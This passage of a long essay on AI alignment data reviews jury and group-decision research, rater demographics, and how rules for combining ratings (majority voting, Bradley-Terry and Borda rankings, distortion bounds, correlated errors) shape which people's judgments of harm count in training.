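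Such records could be far more informative than those of the Florida courts. If raters were assigned at random, a group that makes up 10% of the pool would have at least one member on about 27% of three-person panels. If about 20% of items were labeled harmful, around 64,000 items would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 percentage point in the rate of harmful labels between panels with and without a member of the group. More items would be needed if a few people supplied most of the group's ratings, because their personal habits could look like a group difference.

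A change in rater recruitment could serve the same purpose as the London reform. If a vendor began hiring in a new country on a known date, researchers could compare the labels from before and after. They would have to check that the prompts, the guidelines and the models that wrote the answers had not changed at the same time. A company that updates all three often is unlikely to have kept them fixed.

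No one appears to have published a study of either kind using a developer's harm ratings. Even a good study would show only that the makeup of the rater group changes the labels, unless it included items whose correct label researchers could establish independently. That is possible for only some kinds of harm.

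## Whether discussion brings out what only some members know

Court records show that a jury's makeup can change its verdict, but they don't include what the jurors said to one another. People who favor mixed groups often expect the members to pool what they know. Mixed juries did bring up more facts in Sommers's experiment, but all the jurors had watched the same video, so none had trial evidence that the others lacked. To study pooling, psychologists give each member of a group only part of the evidence.

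### Three jurors and five facts

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes a case in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. Two facts point to guilt, and all three people know both. Three other facts point to innocence, but each person knows only one of them. Assume all five facts carry equal weight.

| | Facts pointing to guilt | Facts pointing to innocence | Better-supported verdict |
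|---|---|---|---|
| Juror 1 | 1, 2 | A | Guilty |
| Juror 2 | 1, 2 | B | Guilty |
| Juror 3 | 1, 2 | C | Guilty |
| All three together | 1, 2 | A, B, C | Not guilty |

If the three members voted without discussion, they would all vote guilty, and an observer might take their agreement as a sign that the case was clear. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the best choice is apparent only when the members combine their information.

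Discussion helps only if the right facts come up. A juror who hears one new fact in the suspect's favor knows two facts on each side, and needs to hear the other new fact as well to favor acquittal. All three jurors will therefore favor acquittal only if each mentions the fact that the other two lack. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others, this happens 51% of the time (0.8³). If each has a 50% chance, it happens 12.5% of the time.

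A fact is more likely to come up in discussion when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 50% chance of mentioning it, a fact that all three jurors know comes up 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), and a fact that only one knows comes up 50% of the time. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) based their account of group discussion partly on this difference. They added that people tend to recall facts that support the option they already prefer, and feel expected to argue for it. A juror who leans toward guilt may therefore never bring up the one fact in the suspect's favor.

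### Groups that missed the best candidate

Stasser and Titus tested their account on 228 psychology students, who met in groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Each candidate's profile contained 16 facts. A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, and by their ratings A was the best candidate.

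In some groups, every member read every fact. In the rest, each member read all four of A's negative facts but only two of its eight positive ones. In some of these groups, members also read all of B's positive facts and only one of its negative ones, which made B look best. In others, half the members read descriptions that favored B and half read descriptions that favored C. Together, the members of each group still had every fact, and they were warned in the instructions that others might know things they did not.

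| | All facts shared | Facts divided, B favored | Facts divided, B and C each favored by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who preferred A before discussion | 67% | 25% | 21% |
| Members who preferred A after discussion | 85% | 20% | 17% |
| Groups that chose A | 83% | 24% | 12% |

When the facts were divided, only seven of 38 groups chose A, and all seven included at least two members who had favored A from the start. Disagreement between supporters of B and C didn't bring out more information, although Stasser and Titus had expected it to.

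Before and after the discussion, the students also listed what they remembered. After it, those in the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read, but not significantly more of its bad points, which they could have learned from one another.

Many later experiments used the same design. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 of them and, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided than when everyone had all of it. This probably means that the odds of success fell to an eighth, since meta-analyses of yes-or-no outcomes usually compare odds. A group with an 83% chance of success under full information would then drop to about 38%. If the probability itself fell to an eighth,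 the group would drop to about 10%. Adding people does not reliably help, because larger groups tend to talk for longer but spend more of the discussion on what everyone already knows.

These experiments are designed to make pooling information difficult. In ordinary groups, the facts that only one member knows may support the same conclusion as the facts everyone knows, and then the group loses little if that member never mentions them.

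### Conditions that help groups share

Groups miss hidden profiles partly because of repetition. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* explains that people are more likely to mention and repeat arguments that everyone shares, and that listeners fail to correct for the repetition. In the three-juror case, fact 1 might come up four times and fact B once, although they carry the same weight. According to Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012), in *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, a group has to discuss its information thoroughly and without bias, and its members then have to consider what they hear just as carefully and impartially. A rater may explain why a remark demeans disabled people, and the other raters may still give the explanation little weight.

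Groups share more information when they believe that a right answer exists. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart (1992) divided the clues to a murder mystery among students, who then discussed it in groups. Among groups told that the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit, 67% succeeded, compared with 35% of groups told that the clues were insufficient and asked for a judgment.

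Raters who discuss harm are usually in the same position as the groups that did worse, because many people regard harm as a matter of opinion. A developer might learn more from a discussion by starting with a narrower question that has an answer, such as what a phrase means in a particular community or how people there use it.

Whether group members know each other also seems to matter. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale compared groups of strangers with groups in which some or all members knew one another. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups with acquainted members did best when each person held unique ones. The researchers concluded that strangers added up their opinions while acquaintances pooled their information. Crowdworkers are almost always strangers, so a one-off discussion among them may only add up their opinions,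 as a vote would.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the emerging choice, made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict. The method may work less well when the best option is harder to see. Repeatedly giving this job to the one disabled member of a rating panel would also be a poor idea.

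### How discussion moves judgments of punishment

Hidden-profile experiments are designed to have a best answer, but jurors deciding how severely to punish a company have no such answer to find, and neither do most harm raters. *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. Each six-person jury considered a case in which a company's product or conduct had injured someone. In one case, a train hit a driver who had gone around a lowered gate after another train had blocked the crossing for over an hour.

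Each juror first recorded a private judgment. The six jurors then tried to reach a unanimous verdict on how harshly to punish the company, on a scale from 0 to 8, and on how many dollars it should pay in punitive damages. Sunstein and colleagues compared each verdict with the median of the jurors' private judgments.

On the 0-to-8 scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. For example, a jury whose members began at 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7 might agree on 7, while a jury that began at 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3 might agree on 0. Dollar awards shifted only upward, with juries systematically awarding more than their median member had wanted. The researchers call this a severity shift and think it happens because arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made dollar awards more erratic.

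Exxon paid for much of this research, as it had for the team's earlier study. The finding about ratings is more relevant to feedback pools than the one about dollars, because raters use scales with fixed ends.

Jurors could move toward the ends of the scale because they learn something from one another. Stasser and Titus describe a case in which seven arguments favor one option and four favor the other. Each of three people knows all four arguments for the weaker option but only five of the seven for the stronger one, so each leans slightly toward the stronger option. If they share everything they know, each then has seven arguments against four and good reason to become more confident. But jurors who merely follow the majority would move in the same direction, so the shift alone doesn't show whether anyone learned anything.

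The shift also means that developers can't use labels agreed in discussion interchangeably with averages of private ratings. If a dataset contains both, the discussed answers may look more clearly harmful or more clearly safe only because raters discussed them.

### Changing minds without changing verdicts

*The Effects of Racial Diversity in Citizen Decision-Making Bodies* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and colleagues, 2024) used these mock juries to study race. It analyzed 449 juries with 2,694 members, and its appendix takes its descriptions of the 15 cases from the original research team. Its results and the severity shift therefore come from largely the same discussions, held in Phoenix, Arizona, and are not independent evidence about how juries talk.

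People of color in the study wanted companies punished more harshly than White people did. The original team had assigned jurors to groups at random, so Karpowitz and colleagues could compare similar people who had sat with different numbers of jurors of color. In the private judgments jurors recorded between the two rounds of discussion, both White jurors and jurors of color favored harsher punishment when more people of color sat on their jury.

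Yet juries with more people of color did not reach harsher verdicts. One reason is that jurors of color were outnumbered. The sample was 85% White, and *Supplementary Materials for Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups* (2024), which covers 407 of the juries, shows that few had more than one member of color.

| Jurors of color on the jury | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of juries | 137 | 194 | 66 | 9 | 1 |

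Of the 270 mixed juries, 72% had only one juror of color. Every mixed jury in Sommers's experiment had two Black members.

Being outnumbered does not explain everything. Karpowitz and colleagues also compared jurors whose opinions were equally far from the rest of their jury's. Such dissenters usually have less influence on the verdict than jurors near the middle, but according to the JOP Blog summary, this disadvantage was about 50% larger for dissenters of color than for White ones. The gap remained even though the verdict had to be unanimous, which meant any juror could have blocked it.

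Transcripts of the discussions suggest how the gap might arise. According to the supplementary materials, jurors mentioned a punishment level a median of three times per round if only one member had favored it at the start, and six times if two had. Juries almost always settled on the level they had mentioned most. White jurors had more allies with exactly the same preference, but this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for whether a juror wanted any punishment at all. Jurors of color were thus more likely to be alone in their preference because their opinions were unusual, and preferences held by only one juror got less attention.

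White jurors also talked more. In juries with at least two members of color, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for jurors' preferences, how far these were from the group's, and who served as foreperson. The difference did not clearly depend on how many White members the jury had. The evidence about individual speakers comes from only the 147 juries in which coders could attribute at least 80% of the words to individual jurors. Coders matched voices to jurors partly by the preferences people stated, so men and people with unusual preferences are overrepresented.

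This result suggests that asking a feedback pool to agree on a single label is risky. If six raters score an answer separately and the developer averages their scores, each rater contributes a sixth of the result, whatever their race. But if the six must agree on a score, raters whose opinions and background both differ from the group's may have less than a sixth of the influence.

### Raters who discuss their labels

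Some annotation projects already include discussion. Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, labeled 1,954 short audio clips in English and Spanish as toxic or not. Each clip lasted two to eight seconds. The annotators, three for each language, were researchers on the project and spoke different varieties of the language, such as British and American English. They worked in three stages:

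1. **Rating alone.** Each annotator labeled every clip in the language. All three agreed on 66% of clips and two of the three on 32%. On the remaining 2%, each gave a different answer.
2. **Reviewing the majority label.** Each annotator looked at the majority label for every clip and flagged the ones they disputed. Clips without a majority went forward automatically. In all, 7% went on to discussion.
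3. **Discussing.** The person who had flagged a clip explained why, and the annotators for that language tried to agree.

At the end, the annotators still disagreed on eight clips. They agreed that it was impossible to tell whether another 40 were toxic, often because the answer depended on who was speaking or what came before. This happened with a term that can be either a racial slur or a reclaimed word, because the guidelines prohibited guessing the speaker's identity. Some clips became clearer when the group went back to the audio instead of relying on the transcript.

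Discussion seems to have settled most of the clips that reached it, and the annotators used it to share cultural knowledge. But the review before it may have removed many disputes that deserved discussion. Annotators had disagreed on 34% of clips, and only 7% reached discussion, so the outvoted annotator let the majority label stand on at least 79% of the disputed clips. Some had probably noticed their own mistakes. Others may have kept their opinion but decided that a clip of a few seconds was not worth arguing about with two colleagues. Nobody can tell these cases apart, because the annotators could see the majority label while they decided.

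Bell and colleagues warn that projects with crowdworkers, who usually label in a single pass, may dismiss such subtleties as noise. Their own annotators also had advantages over crowdworkers, since they knew one another, met often during the first stage to refine the guidelines, and all contributed to the paper.

In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) also had annotators judge whether sentences contained bias against autistic people, first separately and then together. In the joint session, they rated sentences on a fixed scale, answered questions from which an algorithm calculated a score, and ranked sentences. They had already used versions of all three methods alone. One benefit of the discussion was that they simplified the labeling scale.

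In a preliminary study, Rizvi found that annotators had trouble agreeing even with their own earlier labels, so a rating that changes after a discussion might have changed anyway. To measure the effect of discussion, researchers would need a second group of raters who judge the same items twice without talking in between.

In *STELA*, a Google DeepMind project, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) used discussion to learn what people valued, not to measure how far talking changed their ratings. They held discussions with four groups that have historically been underrepresented in the United States, and used language models' answers to find out what each group wanted from AI systems and what worried it. They concluded that this can draw out norms that people hold but have not put into words. A developer who sees only that someone clicked "harmful" has to guess the rule behind the click.

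Few studies have directly measured how harm ratings change when raters exchange reasons. Ho and Yin's experiment with pairs of workers used tasks with right answers, where one person can more easily persuade another.

### Choosing between written reasons and conversation

The "inspiration" remark could easily be a hidden profile. In a made-up example, three raters all notice that the remark sounds kind and that the advice after it is good. One also knows that wheelchair users constantly hear such praise from strangers. Another has worked in recruitment and knows that such praise goes with low expectations. The third has read disability writers who object to it. Each rater has two reasons to mark the answer safe and one to mark it harmful, so all three mark it safe, even though the group as a whole has three reasons to mark it harmful and only two to mark it safe.

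A process like the one Bell and colleagues used would never send this answer to discussion, since nobody disagreed. Developers who send only disputed items to discussion will find differences of opinion but can miss knowledge scattered among people who agree. They could reduce the problem by also sending a random sample of items with unanimous labels, especially on subjects where experience varies a lot.

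Asking raters to write down their reasons would probably help most when the missing knowledge fits in a sentence or two, such as the meaning of a slang term or the history of a stereotype. Everyone can write before hearing from anyone else, which prevents the most talkative member from setting the topic. *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams* (Jiménez-Rodríguez, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues, 2011) offers some support for using writing. It combined 94 studies with about 5,600 groups and found that working through technology instead of face to face improved the sharing of information that only one member held. The technology included video calls as well as writing, so the result is only a rough guide to how raters would respond to written comments.

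If raters see how many others chose each label, along with the reasons, they may join the majority. A developer could measure this by showing one group only the counts and another only the reasons, and having a third rate the item again with no new information. If the counts alone change ratings as much as the reasons do, the apparent agreement is mostly conformity.

**Separate group discussions** make sense when a group is a small part of the rater pool. Suppose a group makes up 10% of raters, and the developer forms discussion groups of six at random. About 47% of the discussions will include at least one member of the group, but three-quarters of those will include exactly one. That person would be in the same position as the jurors of color with unusual opinions, for whom discussion went badly. In a separate discussion, members can work out what they object to without first convincing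 a majority.

The severity shift is a reason for caution about discussion. If members of a group already consider a type of remark fairly harmful, talking among themselves may lead them to rate it as more harmful than most did before. The increase could come from pooled experience or mutual encouragement. The developer should keep the ratings members gave before they talked, and treat the discussion mainly as a source of reasons.

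Full discussion among different kinds of rater is worth the time mainly when people need to question one another, for instance because an answer is long or its meaning depends on context. Bell's annotators spent 30 to 45 seconds on a clip, or about two minutes in total for three people. A two-minute conversation among all three would add six minutes of work and roughly quadruple the total. Discussing only 7% of items would add about a fifth to the total time.

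A developer who pays raters to discuss their judgments should ask each rater for a private rating afterward instead of a joint label. In the Phoenix juries, private judgments moved toward the views of jurors of color, but the verdicts did not show that those jurors had persuaded anyone.

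## How the method of combining ratings decides whose judgment counts

The developer has to combine the raters' individual judgments into a training signal. The same judgments can produce different signals, depending on the rule for combining them.

### One pair of answers under two rules

Take the interview answer again, with the remark about inspiration (x) and without it (y). In an invented pool, nondisabled raters find the remark kind and choose x over y 60% of the time, while disabled raters choose x only 5% of the time. If disabled raters make up a share s of the pool, and everyone rates equally often, the share of comparisons that x wins is:

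P = 0.60(1 − s) + 0.05s

If 10% of the raters are disabled, x wins 54.5% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win rate of P corresponds to a reward difference of ln(P / (1 − P)). The difference here is 0.18 in favor of x, so training pushes the model to include the remark. If half the raters are disabled, x wins only 32.5%, the difference is −0.73, and training pushes the model to drop the remark. The difference becomes negative once disabled raters make up more than about 18% of the pool.

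These figures assume that the developer trains on every individual comparison. Many developers instead show each pair to several raters and keep only the majority's choice. With three randomly chosen raters, the majority picks x with probability 3P² − 2P³.

| Disabled raters in the pool | x wins, individual comparisons | Reward difference | x wins, majority of three | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
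| 0% | 60.0% | 0.41 | 64.8% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 54.5% | 0.18 | 56.7% | 0.27 |
| 20% | 49.0% | −0.04 | 48.5% | −0.06 |
| 50% | 32.5% | −0.73 | 24.8% | −1.11 |

Taking a majority vote before training exaggerates the lead of whichever answer is ahead, because a 2–1 split and a 3–0 split both become a single record for the winner. The tipping point stays at 18% disabled raters, but below it, voting moves the reward further from what disabled raters prefer. Larger panels make this worse. With 10% disabled raters, x wins about 58% of majority votes on panels of five and about 82% on panels of 101. If the developer trains on individual comparisons instead, x wins 54.5% of them however many people rate.

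### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which answer a rater chose but not how much the choice mattered. A disabled rater who finds a remark in one answer mildly annoying and another who is deeply hurt by it may both choose the answer without it. The Bradley-Terry formula recovers some of this information from how consistently people choose, but once they always reject the answer with the remark, their choices can't show how strongly they object to it.

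If each group's choices reflect the strength of its preference on a common scale, nondisabled raters favor x by 0.405 points and disabled raters favor y by 2.944. In a pool with 15% disabled raters, the average preference is 0.85 × 0.405 − 0.15 × 2.944 = −0.10, in favor of y. But raters choose x in 51.75% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score x 0.07 points higher than y.

If the remark hurt disabled raters twice as much, they would choose x about 0.3% of the time instead of 5%. The average preference would fall from −0.10 to −0.54, but the learned difference would fall only from 0.07 to 0.04.

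They also leave out who objected. If each person supplies one anonymous comparison, the records from this pool look the same as those from a pool in which everyone chooses x 51.75% of the time. A developer who collects many comparisons from each rater and stores them under a rater ID could at least see that some people nearly always reject answers like x.

### How a third answer can reverse the order

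*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes standard training when raters' choices depend on something the reward model cannot see, such as who the rater is. It proves that, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of beating the other answers. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot.

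With only two answers, the Borda count favors whichever wins more comparisons. A third can change the order of the first two. Suppose answer z is curt, with no remark and little advice. Nondisabled raters think it clearly worse than the others, and choose x over z 98% of the time and y over z 97% of the time. Disabled raters put it in the middle. They choose y over z 81% of the time, but z over x just as often. With 15% disabled raters, the pooled results are:

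| | Wins against the other of x and y | Wins against z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 51.75% | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| y | 48.25% | 94.6% | 71.4% |

The reward model now ranks y above x, even though x still beats y when raters compare them directly. Adding z helps disabled raters here because the comparisons with z reveal more of how strongly they object to x, but a different third answer could hurt them. The developer can therefore change the ranking by choosing which answers to show, without any rater changing an opinion.

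Raters can also exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If about 6% of nondisabled raters chose z over y when they preferred y, x would return to the top. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to give voters an incentive to do this.

In their example, a chatbot advises high school students on college. Most of the students who rate it come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, American federal aid for students with low incomes. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but greatly harms those who need the money.

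The learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden differences between raters affect every answer in the same way, like random noise. Harm that falls on one group breaks this condition, because x divides the raters in a way that y does not. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, however many the developer collects.

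Asking raters to score each answer would preserve information about how severe the harm is, and a model fitted to the scores by ordinary least squares would learn their average. But groups use rating scales differently, as the ratings in DIVE showed, and a few people who give extreme scores can strongly affect the average. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. For harm ratings, a developer has reason to collect both kinds of judgment on at least a sample of items and look closely at the items where the two disagree.

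### How much benefit the comparisons can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much value users can lose because of this missing information. They assume that each user values every answer between 0 and 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any model could achieve to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half the value they could have had.

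The proof uses a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose 20% of users value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, perhaps because only a avoids a remark that hurts them. The remaining 80% value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. Averaged over all users, a is worth 0.20 and each other answer is worth 0.08, so a is 2.5 times as good.

How often users pick answer a depends on β, which measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 5, the minority chooses answer a over another answer 99.3% of the time, and the majority does so 37.8% of the time. Together, they choose answer a almost exactly half the time. The other answers also tie with one another, so every comparison splits about evenly. If there are many answers, no method can do much better than picking one at random, so it will probably miss answer a.

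When each user makes one comparison, the distortion of any method is therefore at least:

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.53 when β is 5. More reliable choices make the problem worse, because a person who always picks the preferred answer doesn't show how strong the preference is.

Standard RLHF and DPO can do worse than this minimum. Developers usually keep the trained model close to the original one, and under that limit the distortion of both methods can grow exponentially with β. When raters disagree, a single set of rewards can't match every win rate, so training fits the pairs that raters saw most often. If the original model rarely produces the answers in those pairs, the rewards may be least accurate for the answers it does produce.

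Gölz and colleagues found that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the minimum distortion. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time. But its guarantee covers only the average over all users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the guarantee to each of several groups by letting the model answer them differently. In a test on coffee ratings, this cut the worst-off group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08.

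These results describe worst cases. They show that a large loss is possible even with good comparison data, but they don't measure how much users of real models lose.

### When more raters help

The usual argument for majority voting goes back to a 1785 theorem by the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter is more likely than not to be right, all are equally reliable, and their errors are independent, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a group of three and about 98% in a group of 101.

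The 64.8% also appears in the first row of the table above because the arithmetic is the same. Voting filters out error when there is a right answer and most people tend to see it, but if people split between x and y because the remark affects them differently, it just exaggerates the larger group's preference.

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes a majority less accurate when each voter is usually wrong. Suppose raters are right about most content but each recognizes only 20% of insults that sound like compliments. A majority of three independent raters would recognize about 10% of these insults, and a majority of 11 about 1%. A developer who checked only the raters' overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that a larger panel would catch more of them.

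Errors are rarely independent, even among people who never talk to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists influences that people may have in common, such as evidence, language and working conditions. If none of the raters has heard disabled people object to "inspiration", they will tend to make the same mistake.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each rating has variance v, and any two ratings have correlation r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. An average of n ratings contains n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms of size rv, all divided by n². This gives:

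variance of the average = v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

| Raters | Independent (r = 0) | Correlated (r = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v |
| 5 | 0.20v | 0.44v |
| 20 | 0.05v | 0.34v |
| 100 | 0.01v | 0.31v |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, going from five raters to 100 reduces the variance only from 0.44v to 0.31v, and no number of raters can bring it below 0.3v. Five raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 give a lower variance than those 100, at 0.28v. A developer paying for more ratings may therefore gain more by recruiting people who make different mistakes than by adding people like those already in the pool. This formula covers only errors that vary from item to item, not a bias the whole pool shares.

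Correlated errors are a severe problem among AI graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority choice of 100 human labelers counted as the correct answer for each item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time.

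The panel was right on 72% of items, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same quality. Giving more weight to the more accurate models barely helped. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the task did not involve harm. However, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for product labels, where 21 configurations of AI judges were worth about 2.6 votes.

By Kohli's measure, ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes. The comparison with AI graders favors people because their own majority defined the correct answer, but it still gives some reason to doubt that a panel of AI graders can replace a varied group of people.

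### Split verdicts and hung juries

A jury's voting rule can deprive a minority of influence without removing anyone from the jury. In 1898, Louisiana began to allow non-unanimous juries to convict people of serious crimes. According to the Louisiana magazine 64 Parishes, about 16% of the people eligible for juries in New Orleans were Black, or two on a typical jury of 12. The new rule required only nine votes to convict, so the other ten jurors could convict without the agreement of those two.

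If courts had drawn jurors at random from that population, about 88% of juries would have had at least one Black member, enough to block a conviction under a unanimity rule. Only about 11% would have had the four needed to block a conviction under the new rule. The UNC School of Government's *Ramos v. Louisiana and the Jim Crow Origins of Nonunanimous Juries* quotes the Supreme Court's finding that the rule's drafters meant to ensure that Black jurors' service "would be meaningless".

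The state later raised the requirement to ten votes, but the effect persisted. *The Jim Crow Jury* (Frampton, 2018) examined 199 recent non-unanimous verdicts and found that Black and White jurors regularly reached very different conclusions from the same evidence. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, Black jurors were far more likely to cast "empty votes", dissents that the majority overrode. In *State v. Maxie*, the jury convicted a man although its only Black member held out for acquittal. The U.S. Supreme Court ended the practice in *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), which requires a unanimous verdict to convict someone of a serious offense.

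A majority label doesn't record whether the raters disagreed unless the developer also stores their individual votes. A hung jury ends the trial without a verdict, and the prosecutor may try the case again. This is expensive, but it leaves a record that the jurors disagreed.

A developer could copy the unanimity rule by labeling an item only when all its raters agree and marking the rest as disputed. For the pair x and y, with three raters per panel and a pool that is 10% disabled, 74% of panels would split. But 72% would split even with no disabled raters in the pool, because nondisabled raters often disagree with each other. The developer could therefore learn almost nothing from a split alone about whether a minority objects, and would need to know who dissented or why.

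Developers sometimes drop disputed items to get cleaner data. In this example, that would be worse than voting because it would push the model further toward the remark that disabled raters reject. Among the panels that agree, x wins 63% of the time, and the reward difference rises to 0.54, three times what it would be with individual comparisons.

### Training on the disagreement

If the developer keeps the individual ratings, the model can learn from disagreements among raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested this on HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowdworkers had labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set.

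In the test set, 405 of the 950 disputed posts (42.6%) divided raters only between hate speech and offensive. All three raters objected to these posts but disagreed about how bad they were. That share is moderately high, since an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put about a third of two-way disputes there. Posts that the majority called offensive were disputed most often (67.9%), followed by those it called hate speech (50.5%) and normal (35.5%).

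Raters had also highlighted the words that led them to their label. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words. The disagreements therefore more likely came from different thresholds for hate than from careless reading.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018:

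- **Majority labels.** The model learned one label per post.
- **Soft labels.** The model learned the proportions, so a 2–1 split became 67% and 33%.
- **Separate outputs.** The model learned to predict each of 106 raters individually, and the researchers then averaged the predictions.

| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
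| Accuracy when raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hate versus offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't repair the damage and that developers should change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The accuracy figures only weakly support this conclusion. Accuracy appears to be measured against the majority label, so a model that reproduced the outvoted rater's opinion would score lower. Averaging the 106 predictions also merges the minority's opinions back into a single answer.

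The model trained on majority labels had much higher confidence in its wrong answers, as one would expect if its training labels left out the disagreement among raters. A moderation system could send low-confidence posts to a person, but this works only if the model's confidence is low on the posts it is likely to misclassify.

Despite the paper's title, the data can't show that majority voting silenced a social minority. HateXplain doesn't include the raters' backgrounds, and with three raters per post, the outvoted person may have had an unusual opinion or made a mistake.

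A model can also match the overall spread of opinion while getting every group's opinions wrong. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that reverses these figures still correctly predicts that half of all people choose A. Soft labels have the same weakness if they don't record which group each rating came from.

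Training on the full spread of ratings may also have side effects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small Llama model to reproduce how survey answers were distributed. The model's predictions improved on questions left out of training, but the same training on answers from a game show made it lose some of its creative ability.

The developer could instead use the spread to make the model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. Their data mixed comparisons in which raters had chosen the more helpful answer with comparisons in which they had chosen the less harmful one. The data had no labels showing which instruction applied to each comparison.

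They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 25.1% of cases. When the researchers judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted range, the better of their two models preferred the harmful answer in 13.4%. That model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

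Under this rule, x would probably lose to y even if only 10% of raters were disabled, because the predicted range for x would include their low ratings. But the disagreement in the experiment came from two sets of instructions, not from two groups of people. The rule would also penalize any answer that a small group strongly dislikes, whether or not it harms them.

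## What models learn from different groups of raters

The choice of raters affects users only if it changes how the trained model behaves. Researchers can test this by training copies of the same model on different groups' ratings and comparing how the copies behave.

Early tests used classifiers, models that only sort text into categories. Binns and colleagues (2017) trained some classifiers on men's judgments of offensive comments and others on women's. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, describes a similar later experiment by Al Kuwatly and colleagues (2020), in which the classifiers' performance differed significantly with the raters' first language, age and education. Raters influence chatbots less directly, because chatbots write new text, whereas classifiers only have to reproduce the kind of label they were trained on.

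PRISM, a 2024 project led by Hannah Rose Kirk, studied people's preferences among finished chatbots. Its 1,500 participants from 75 countries talked with 21 models and rated their answers. Which models ranked highest depended partly on whose ratings the researchers sampled. PRISM didn't test what happens when a developer trains a model on one group's ratings instead of another's.

### The same models trained on different groups' feedback

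Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers on five measures, which gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs about gender. The measures were toxicity (rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on a group), stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness.

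Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% below women's, which the paper describes as men rating the answers 18% less toxic. If 40% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 35% of men would. Conservatives' odds of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness were 27% above liberals', and Black participants' odds were 44% above White participants'. Black and White participants hardly differed on toxicity, and Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any measure.

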